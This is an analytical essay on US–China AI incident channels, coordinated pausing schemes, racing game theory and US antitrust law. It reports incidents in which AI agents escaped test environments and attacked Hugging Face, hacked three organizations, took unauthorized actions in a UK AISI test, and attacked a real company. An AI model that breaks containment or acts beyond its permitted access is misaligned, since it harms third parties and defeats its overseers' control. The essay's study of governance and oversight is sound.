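Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the idea before the summit, gave a little more detail in a November 10 speech. He said each country would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an Azerbaijani account of the speech. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to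 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shi and Liu (2026) reported the same week in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that the countries were still establishing the dialogue.

If "incident" keeps its ordinary meaning, the channel would not cover a dangerous ability that has appeared only in tests. It is better suited to an attack by an escaped agent. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would assure the other that agents inside the other's infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered such an attack would also blame a runaway agent, so a warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed anything and included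 the technical traces needed to block the agent.

Someone must also be available to receive a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asked who would be at each end of the line. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. The two militaries now plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the problem partly by agreeing in 1987 to create risk reduction centers, whose staff work around the clock and send notices in fixed formats. A similar arrangement for AI would let duty officers pass on a technical warning without waiting for a minister to take a call.

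Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency gave a more general account, saying Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the military understanding. These accounts do not describe a working incident channel, and it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised November exchange or whether officials met separately. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

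Governments can share only what they know, even through a working channel. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information such a channel would need. They point out that the United States has no federal reporting law, and that China, despite its broad authority over companies, divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialized central body like CAISI.

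An American developer that wanted to warn a Chinese one would have to tell an American official, who would have to decide to use the channel. A Chinese official would then have to choose which companies to tell. No public rule sets a deadline for any of these steps. Officials in either country might also keep the information for their own hackers or soldiers, so a company would have good reason to send only the first of the three messages.

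### Sharing between other governments

Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information, including warnings, with regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided that they have an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The article also protects the serious incident reports that developers of the most capable models send to the AI Office. It does not require anyone to give a warning, and it refers to "regulatory authorities", a term that fits a testing center like CAISI poorly.

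The safety institutes have more experience of working together. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings. Officials in both countries could therefore learn of a danger at the same time, but only in models that the companies chose to submit. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes, which has run joint exercises to make testing methods more comparable. China was not a founding member, and the exercises are not designed to deliver urgent warnings.

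| Link | Status in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In operation, with no published urgent procedure |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests | Carried out in 2025 on released models |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google safety talks | Under way in September, according to OpenAI; contents not public |
| White House accord meetings | Promised |
| US–China dialogue | Announced; Bessent described it as still being set up in November |
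| US–China incident channel | Announced, with no public sign that it is working |
| EU sharing with other countries | Permitted by law, but requires a confidentiality arrangement |
| US–UK joint testing | Used in 2024 on models that companies submitted |

A developer can also contact a foreign government directly, as OpenAI did when it told Australia about its agent and the Medicare portal. That notice was slow, but it reached the government responsible for the affected system without passing through Washington. Contacting Beijing would be harder, because the company would need advice on export controls before sending technical details and could expect questions at home about why it was telling China. It could still safely send a short notice that its agent was inside a Chinese network, with the addresses to block, which is what the victim would need most urgently.

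## Whether a warning makes rivals slow down

A developer that hears of a danger in a rival's model can cheaply take some useful steps, such as running the same test on its own models and limiting which employees can use them. Slowing down costs far more, because customers and investors may move to a company that keeps going. The developer could therefore fully believe the warning and still continue at the same speed.

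### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a procedure that would connect a warning to a pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
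3. The other developers receive notice that someone has found a dangerous model. They also stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme depends heavily on the tests. A company with weak tests will rarely have to pause, and rivals may disagree about which of their models count as "similar". A scheme triggered only by failed capability tests might also not have covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, which happened because a test environment failed to contain them.

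Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what obliges a company to stop.

| Version | What obliges a developer to pause | How it learns that it should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing except public pressure | A notice that it is free to ignore |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | A rival whose model failed a third party's tests must notify the others |
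| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor reports any failure, whether by the developer's own model or a rival's |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | As the law provides |

Felstead argues that the antitrust risk is small for voluntary pausing, considerable for an agreement, and absent when a law requires the pause.

### A game between two developers

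A simple game shows when a warning could be enough without an agreement. It is an invented illustration, and its numbers do not estimate any real company's gains or risks. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue. Each gains 3 if both pause and 4 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 6 and the other gains nothing. A catastrophe costs each of them 10. Its probability is p if one continues and 2p if both do. On average, a company can expect:

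| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company pauses | 3 | −10p |
| Company continues | 6 − 10p | 4 − 20p |

If the rival pauses, continuing is better as long as 6 − 10p is more than 3, which means p is below 0.3. If the rival continues, continuing is better as long as 4 − 20p is more than −10p, which means p is below 0.4. One value from each of the three resulting ranges shows how the best choice changes:

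| p | If the rival pauses | If the rival continues | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Pausing gives 3, continuing 4 | Pausing gives −2, continuing 0 | Continue regardless |
| 0.35 | Pausing gives 3, continuing 2.5 | Pausing gives −3.5, continuing −3 | Do what the rival does |
| 0.45 | Pausing gives 3, continuing 1.5 | Pausing gives −4.5, continuing −5 | Pause regardless |

A warning works by raising the rival's estimate of p. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, both companies still continue, and each expects a payoff of 0 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for every p between 0.05 and 0.3. Below 0.05, the companies do better if both continue.

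If the estimate rises to 0.35, the warning can work, but only with some assurance that the other company will stop too. Pausing is the better choice when the chance that the rival pauses is greater than 4 − 10p, where p is the estimate. That threshold is 80 percent when p is 0.32, 50 percent when it is 0.35 and 20 percent when it is 0.38, so companies need less trust in each other as the danger grows. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar situation between rivals seeking a decisive strategic advantage. Its payoffs favor racing only if the opponent also races. The paper offers that conclusion tentatively, and argues with more confidence that one side's racing can persuade the other that it has to race.

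Above 0.4 the warning suffices, and a company that believes it will stop without a promise from anyone.

Assurance can also help below 0.3, where a warning alone fails, but it has to be stronger. Suppose p is 0.2 and the companies have agreed to pause. A company that secretly continues expects 4 instead of 3. If the other company can detect this and restart at once, the cheater's result moves toward the 0 that each gets when both continue, and keeping the agreement becomes the better choice. A penalty larger than 1 for breaking the agreement would have the same effect. This is the main argument for backing the scheme with a contract, an auditor or a law.

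The game assumes that both companies know p and agree on it. Some evidence also suggests that people in a race respond less to the size of a risk than to their opponent's moves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

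The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would lead to safer choices, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a further analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the most detailed model. They also tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind.

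These later findings are exploratory, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone. But if the pattern holds for companies, a developer that wants its rivals to slow down may achieve more by showing them that it has stopped than by sending a higher estimate of the danger.

### Whether rivals believe the sender

A company that persuades its rival to pause while it continues gets the best commercial result in the game, 6 instead of 4. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to doubt the warning. Suppose the rival thought p was 0.1 and now hears that p is 0.5, which would make catastrophe certain if both continued. If it gives the warning a 50 percent chance of being right, its own estimate rises only to 0.3, the point at which a joint pause becomes the better choice. It would have to be more than 75 percent sure that the warning was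 right before it paused alone.

Companies and governments already read public warnings as self-interested. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Another state newspaper, China Daily, compared the proposal to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The blogger Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the possible readings of Amodei's essay, though he considers Amodei mostly honest.

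A technical warning is easier to check than an essay because the rival can run the test itself. But the test can confirm the warning only if the rival's model is already good enough to show the same ability. A developer six months behind would see its own model fail the hacking test and might conclude that the danger was exaggerated, or that it had six months before it needed to act.

Under the Alaga–Schuett scheme, the company that finds a danger must stop before its rivals do, so it cannot profit from their pause by continuing. Pausing alone is therefore some evidence for the company's warning, a point the usual objection to a lone pause leaves out. The evidence is weaker if the company had to stop anyway to repair its model. A mutual auditor would be more convincing still, because it sells no competing product and can confirm the result without revealing whose model failed.

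### When more information makes a race riskier

A warning about a dangerous capability also reveals the sender's progress to rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how this knowledge can increase the danger.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, distributed uniformly between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which ranges from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each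 team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. At enmity 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it knew less, it might not notice how close the other team was. Armstrong and colleagues found that it was always safest when no team knew any team's capability. But their claim that more knowledge always increases the danger is too broad. When enmity is low and taking risks matters more than capability, sharing everything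 is safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the second row.

The model gives only limited support to the view that companies should not warn each other. Its teams already know how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, and the researchers varied only what the teams know about capability, whereas a warning is mostly news about danger. The teams also cannot pause or make agreements, though the researchers suggest that friendlier teams could agree to move away from the dangerous result.

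But their reasoning is another argument for keeping test scores and training plans out of a warning. The same applies to replies, because a company that learns from a rival's reply that it is only slightly ahead may cut its own testing short.

### Developers that never hear

A company that does not receive a warning will usually continue, so the companies that did receive it face a rival that will not stop. In the game, this raises the value of p at which they would pause from 0.3 to 0.4, so a warning that p lies between those values does not make them pause, even if they would have trusted one another. Above 0.4 they would still pause, but the risk would fall only from 2p to p.

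The Frontier Model Forum does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer, so a warning sent only through the Forum would not solve this problem. Their absence is also a reason to send the shortest version of a warning widely, even to companies the sender does not trust with the details.

### What the companies have said about pausing

In June 2026, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It named three conditions for a meaningful pause:

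- Several well-resourced labs in several countries agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement settles what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic's position fits the middle range of the game, where a company would rather pause, but only if its rivals do too. Anthropic also says verification is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, their inputs have many other uses, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Governments took decades to build ways to verify arms treaties. Anthropic adds that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. This underrates a lone pause as a signal, though nobody has tested whether such a signal would persuade a competitor.

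Employees of several companies made a similar point the following month. On July 28, 1,134 people published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. By the next day, the statement had 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

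The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes their acknowledgment of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Their request was more modest than the Future of Life Institute's in 2023, which called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed that letter and no lab paused. The 2026 signatories work for the companies that would have to stop, so their statement is better evidence that many people at those companies believe the danger is real. It also shows that they do not expect this belief alone to make the companies slow down.

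Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the usual term for it. The term fits only if each company would continue even when it was sure the others had stopped. Anthropic says it would stop in that case. If the same is true of the others, they have less need for punishments than for a way to trust each other. Such claims are hard to verify because a company loses nothing by promising to stop under conditions that have not occurred.

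*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: the growing use of AI to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wants every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it, which is how a rival would ideally treat any warning.

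The game assumes that a company causes no risk if it pauses, but a real pause only postpones the danger unless developers use the time to reduce it. Amodei's essay also addresses this problem. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says current models are strong enough, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan would begin with embedded evaluators at each company, move on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then try to include authoritarian governments. He does not use "pacing" to mean stopping all training.

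Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected coordination. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote about Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful because customers will not want agents that ignore their instructions and companies face liability for harm. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also supported independent evaluators and suggested that labs use most of their computing power to serve users rather than to make AI improve itself.

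Part of this is convincing. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store after its release, so the delay did not ruin Meta's chances. A company that pauses alone may lose less than the game assumes, at least if it keeps training while it delays a product. Liability also matters, because if each company lost 20 instead of 10 in a catastrophe, the game's two thresholds would fall from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.15 and 0.2.

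But a company cannot lose more than it owns, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Companies that consider only their own losses will therefore continue at levels of risk that the public would reject. Meta's own incentives did not prevent an incident in early August, when its model Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during a test that Irregular ran, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. The same article quotes an essay from that month in which Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American models by even one month could seriously damage the country's lead. He may distinguish between a delay that a company chooses and one that a government imposes, but either would give competitors abroad the same month.

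Zuckerberg repeated his refusal in October. Forlini concluded that a slowdown is only as effective as its weakest link, so without Meta there might effectively be no slowdown. In the game this is true when p is between 0.3 and 0.4, because the others will pause only if everyone does. If they came to believe the danger was greater, they would have reason to pause regardless of what Meta did.

### The pauses of 2026

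Developers did pause some of their work in 2026. The pauses made public between July and September had these causes:

| Pause | Reason given | Part played by a rival's warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic suspends cybersecurity evaluations, July 23 | Incidents in its own tests | A rival's public disclosure led to the review that found them |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face attack by its own agents | None known |
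| OpenAI stops some work on its Astra models until it meets stricter security rules | Its own finding that Astra may have critical hacking ability | None known |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, disclosed around September 1 | Incidents with its own models, including one in a UK AISI test | Indirect, through the July review |
| Meta delays Muse for several months | Safety and security | None, according to Zuckerberg |

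Anthropic's July suspension of its cybersecurity evaluations is the closest case to a pause that followed a rival's warning. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's July 21 disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to check the logs of its own security tests. According to McCann's *OpenAI, Now Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic suspended all the evaluations on July 23, confirmed by July 24 that its models had broken into three organizations, and began to notify them on July 27. Two of the three had reportedly not known about the break-ins. Almost all the delay since April was therefore in detecting them.

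Anthropic stopped its hacking tests two days after a competitor's disclosure and before it had finished confirming its own incidents. It is unclear whether the disclosure alone would have led to the pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* credits the disclosure with prompting the company's investigation but attributes the pause to what had happened in its own tests. The pause was also a small sacrifice, because a few weeks without hacking tests may delay a release but does not give up a lead in the way that halting a large training run might.

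The longer pause followed the same pattern, with Anthropic slowing down alone and only in some areas while saying that anything larger had to be collective. Nolan (2026) reported that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a UK AISI test. Anthropic told Axios it used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In the post that disclosed the pause, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

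OpenAI's disclosure was useful to Anthropic because it described a specific failure that another company could look for in its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. Anthropic's response is the best evidence so far that a rival's warning changes behavior, but the company paused because of what it found when it checked its own systems. No developer in these cases publicly attributed a pause in training to a danger found only in a competitor's model. Private warnings through the Forum are confidential, so one could have influenced a decision without the public learning of it.

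## When cooperation between rivals breaks antitrust law

Antitrust law had little to do with the pauses of 2026, because each company seems to have stopped its own work for its own reasons. It matters once one company's decision to stop depends on another's. The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Because any contract restrains its signers, the Supreme Court has long applied the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that competitors made an agreement and that it was unreasonable.

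### How courts find an agreement

Companies can form an agreement without signing or saying anything. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which a nod at a trade dinner could show. Felstead cites a Justice Department manual under which the agreement itself is the crime, even if the companies never carry it out. An agreement to pause could therefore be a violation even if it collapsed the next day, though customers who had lost nothing could not claim damages.

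Companies that conspire seldom put their agreements in writing, so courts often rely on circumstantial evidence. Similar behavior alone is not enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), phone and internet customers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They pointed out that none of the companies had tried to enter, and quoted a chief executive who had suggested that doing so might make quick money but would not be right. The Supreme Court threw out the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not entering the others' territories.

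Plaintiffs therefore look for "plus factors", such as contacts between the companies, a motive to conspire, or behavior that would make no sense for a company acting alone. Halting a training run while rivals continue is expensive, so several AI developers pausing at once can look like an example of the last factor. The developers can answer that each had its own incidents to deal with, and the public record mostly supports this for the pauses between July and September 2026.

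In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding that eight film distributors had conspired, without proof that they had talked to one another. The manager of a Texas cinema business had sent them a letter with all eight names on it, asking them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for certain films and stop showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely went along. The Court upheld the finding because each distributor knew that the others had the same proposal and that it would work only if nearly all of them accepted. A public essay asking every frontier developer to slow down has some of the same features.

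### Per se rule and rule of reason

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering why the companies made them. The rule covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, if the restriction is "naked", that is, not part of some wider useful cooperation. Felstead thinks a court could condemn an agreement between two developers on a minimum price for their safest models as price fixing, even if they made it so that both could afford more safety research.

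Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to prove substantial harm to competition, usually by showing that the companies have market power and that prices rose or output or quality fell. The companies can then argue that the agreement benefits competition, for example by making a product better. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, usually because they cannot prove the harm, so the choice of test often decides the result. Courts also use an intermediate "quick look" test for agreements whose harm would be obvious to anyone with a basic knowledge of economics.

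*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is one of the two Supreme Court decisions that matter most for a pause. The NCAA, the governing body of American college sport, had capped the number of football games that its members could show on television. An output cap among competitors would normally be illegal per se, but the Court applied the rule of reason because college football can't exist unless the teams agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. The NCAA still lost, because the Court found that its television plan raised prices and reduced the number of broadcasts. The Court also refused to accept protecting ticket sales as a justification, because shielding a product from competition does not benefit competition. Opponents of a pause quote the opinion's strong language against output limits, but it is also a good precedent for a defendant who wants a court to apply the rule of reason.

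In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics prohibited competitive bidding by barring members from discussing fees until a client had chosen them. The society argued that price competition would produce cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The engineers therefore could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition was bad for their field.

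A restriction can escape the per se rule if it is ancillary, meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary to it. Felstead cites *Polk Bros. v. Forest City* (1985), in which an appliance seller and a building supplies seller built a store together and promised not to sell each other's main products. Each shop would draw customers to the other, and neither company would have invested if its neighbor could take its sales. A federal appeals court therefore applied the rule of reason, although a promise not to compete would normally be illegal per se.

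Exchanging information is a separate problem, because competitors can use it to coordinate without promising anything. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that even an exchange of prices is not illegal per se. Courts ask how many sellers there are, and whether the information is current or old, public or private, general or specific to one company. Sharing an old industry average is fairly safe, but a large seller risks breaking the law if it privately tells another its plans for next quarter.

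### Who can sue

| Plaintiff | What it can seek |
| --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Court orders; criminal penalties, with fines of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for individuals |
| Federal Trade Commission | Orders to stop "unfair methods of competition", a wider category than Section 1 |
| State attorneys general | Court orders, damages for their residents, and penalties under state antitrust law |
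| Customers and other private plaintiffs | Three times their proven loss, legal fees and court orders |

Criminal charges over a public pause for safety are unlikely, since prosecutors mostly reserve them for secret price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Private lawsuits are the larger danger. Suppose an illegal slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. They would lose $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which would have no right under federal law to make the others contribute.

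A promise of leniency from Washington does not remove this risk. As Felstead points out, state attorneys general do not have to follow the federal agencies' decisions about which cases to bring. Subscribers do not have to follow those decisions either.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

No court has ruled on any of the following steps between AI developers, so the table gives likely outcomes.

| Step | Have rivals agreed? | Likely treatment in the United States |
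| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing a vulnerability | Yes, but only to exchange information | Rule of reason, with little risk |
| Reporting a failed capability test | Yes, if they have a sharing arrangement | Rule of reason, with more risk |
| Announcing one's own pause | No | Lawful, unless other evidence points to a deal |
| Saying "we will pause if others do" | Not until someone accepts | Possible FTC case; Section 1 if rivals respond |
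| Accepting an auditor whose finding stops everyone | Probably | Disputed |
| Signing a pausing agreement | Yes | Per se rule, unless the companies persuade the court otherwise |
| Promising to stop competing with and assist another project | Once the other project accepts | Probably rule of reason, and merger law if the two combine |

#### Sharing a vulnerability

In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled that cement manufacturers had not broken antitrust law by exchanging details of their contracts to prevent fraud. Contractors had been reserving cement for one building job from several suppliers at a fixed price, then taking extra deliveries when the market price rose. Frontier Model Forum members do something similar when they pool evidence about Chinese companies copying their models. Sharing a jailbreak probably carries even less antitrust risk, because it has no obvious connection with prices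 or release dates and lets each recipient improve its own product.

The antitrust argument against sharing a dangerous finding depends on what else the companies share with it and what they do afterward. An article in ProMarket warns that a security alliance of large technology companies could violate Section 1 because the partners would share sensitive information. The risk grows if the companies agree on when each will release a fix, or if they all cut off the same suspicious customer, which could look like a group boycott. Each company should decide separately what to do with the information.

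#### Reporting a failed capability test

A report that an unreleased model can break into company networks protects people outside the market. It need not include prices, customers or release dates, and recipients can use it to test their own models. Harm to competition would be hard to prove from one such message, especially if it reveals only that something was found.

However, the recipients also learn something about the sender's next product. There are only a few frontier developers, and each closely guards its training plans. A rival that knows the sender's model has failed a test can guess that the release will be late, and may slow down without fear of losing customers. Antitrust lawyers usually worry about this effect, but the sender may be hoping for it. The most legally dangerous document would be a reply promising that the recipient will also hold back its model. A company that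 decides to wait should record its own reasons and not tell the sender about the decision.

#### Announcing one's own pause

A company may decide on its own what to develop and sell. Rivals may also watch and react to one another without breaking Section 1 (Felstead, citing *Twombly*).

Still, companies can use public announcements to negotiate with each other. In the early 1990s, the Justice Department accused the major American airlines of using their shared fare database this way. An airline would post a higher fare that took effect weeks later, wait to see whether others matched it, and withdraw it if they did not. The airlines settled and accepted limits on such postings. A developer announcing a pause can reduce suspicion by addressing customers and regulators, explaining what went wrong with its own model, and restarting when its own tests allow. If it says it will restart as soon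 as a named rival does, the announcement looks like an offer to coordinate with that rival.

#### Saying "we will pause if others do"

Anthropic's June 2026 statement that it would expect to pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so is close to this. A conditional offer that nobody accepts is not an agreement, so it cannot break Section 1 by itself. Anthropic can also argue that it was contributing to a public debate. It set conditions that nobody could yet meet and later asked for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing, which a secret cartel would be unlikely to do.

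The FTC can act against a company for inviting a rival to collude even if the rival never accepts. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, over a call with stock analysts two years earlier. On the call, the chief executive said Valassis would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival responded in kind. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although it did not allege that the rival had accepted, and Valassis agreed to an order forbidding such invitations. A conditional promise to pause is less specific than the Valassis plan and concerns safety instead of price. But if several rivals soon said they would pause too, and then did, a plaintiff could bring a plausible case based on *Interstate Circuit*.

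#### A common auditor

Felstead finds the mutual auditor version of the Alaga–Schuett scheme, in which developers sign contracts only with the auditor, more defensible than a pact among the developers. If the auditor is independent and applies objective tests that leave no room for discretion, the companies could argue for the rule of reason by analogy with industries where rivals have to cooperate for the product to exist.

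The Supreme Court has also been fairly tolerant of safety standards written by neutral experts. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. The steel companies lost, but the Court recognized that standards can benefit competition if experts judge the merits and the process keeps out members who want to suppress a rival's product. An auditor that the developers cannot instruct would come close to meeting those conditions.

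However, separate contracts with one auditor do not hide a common plan if each developer signs because the others have signed. Felstead objects that the scheme would still let one firm's failed test suppress another firm's output. This feature is the hardest to defend, but a different contract could avoid most of the problem. After one model fails, the auditor could require the other developers only to run the same test on their own models within a few days, and to stop if those models fail. Companies whose models passed would continue, so none would have to stop because of a competitor's result, but the arrangement would protect less against dangers that the test misses.

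#### A signed pausing agreement

The companies' best argument is that judges have no experience with such agreements. The per se rule applies to conduct that courts know is almost always harmful, and the Supreme Court has hesitated to extend it to unfamiliar arrangements. A short pause after a failed test, with public terms and an outside evaluator who decides when it ends, does not closely resemble a price cartel.

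But the companies would be signing an output restriction, a promise not to develop or release products. Felstead notes that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause more effective are also what a plaintiff would use to prove the agreement and its terms. In the game between two developers, companies tempted to cheat needed these same assurances.

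#### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains what lawyers call the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

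Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and that the case-by-case agreements would supply the missing element of a Section 1 case, an agreement between companies. He also notes that the charter does not define which projects qualify or when they are "close", so OpenAI may never have to act on the promise.

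In OpenAI's favor, real assistance would combine staff, computers and research in one project, and a promise not to compete with that project while working on it looks like an ancillary restraint, similar to the one tied to the shared store in *Polk Bros*. But one of the strongest competitors would be leaving the market just as a rival was about to gain the most valuable product in it. If OpenAI handed over its assets, merger law could also apply.

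Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, treat the clause as a serious option and accept that it could require a company to "effectively shut down or fundamentally change" its business. They think the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify that sacrifice. Ideally, they would have companies commit now to clauses that take effect later. That is reasonable as a safety measure, since a company may be less willing to promise once it is about to win or lose. But in American law an agreement can be illegal from the day the parties make it, so signing early would also bring the antitrust risk forward by years.

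### Whether a pause restricts output

A plaintiff who attacks a signed pause under the per se rule would argue that it restricts output and is not ancillary to any wider project. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the plaintiff would argue that judges cannot weigh safety as a benefit.

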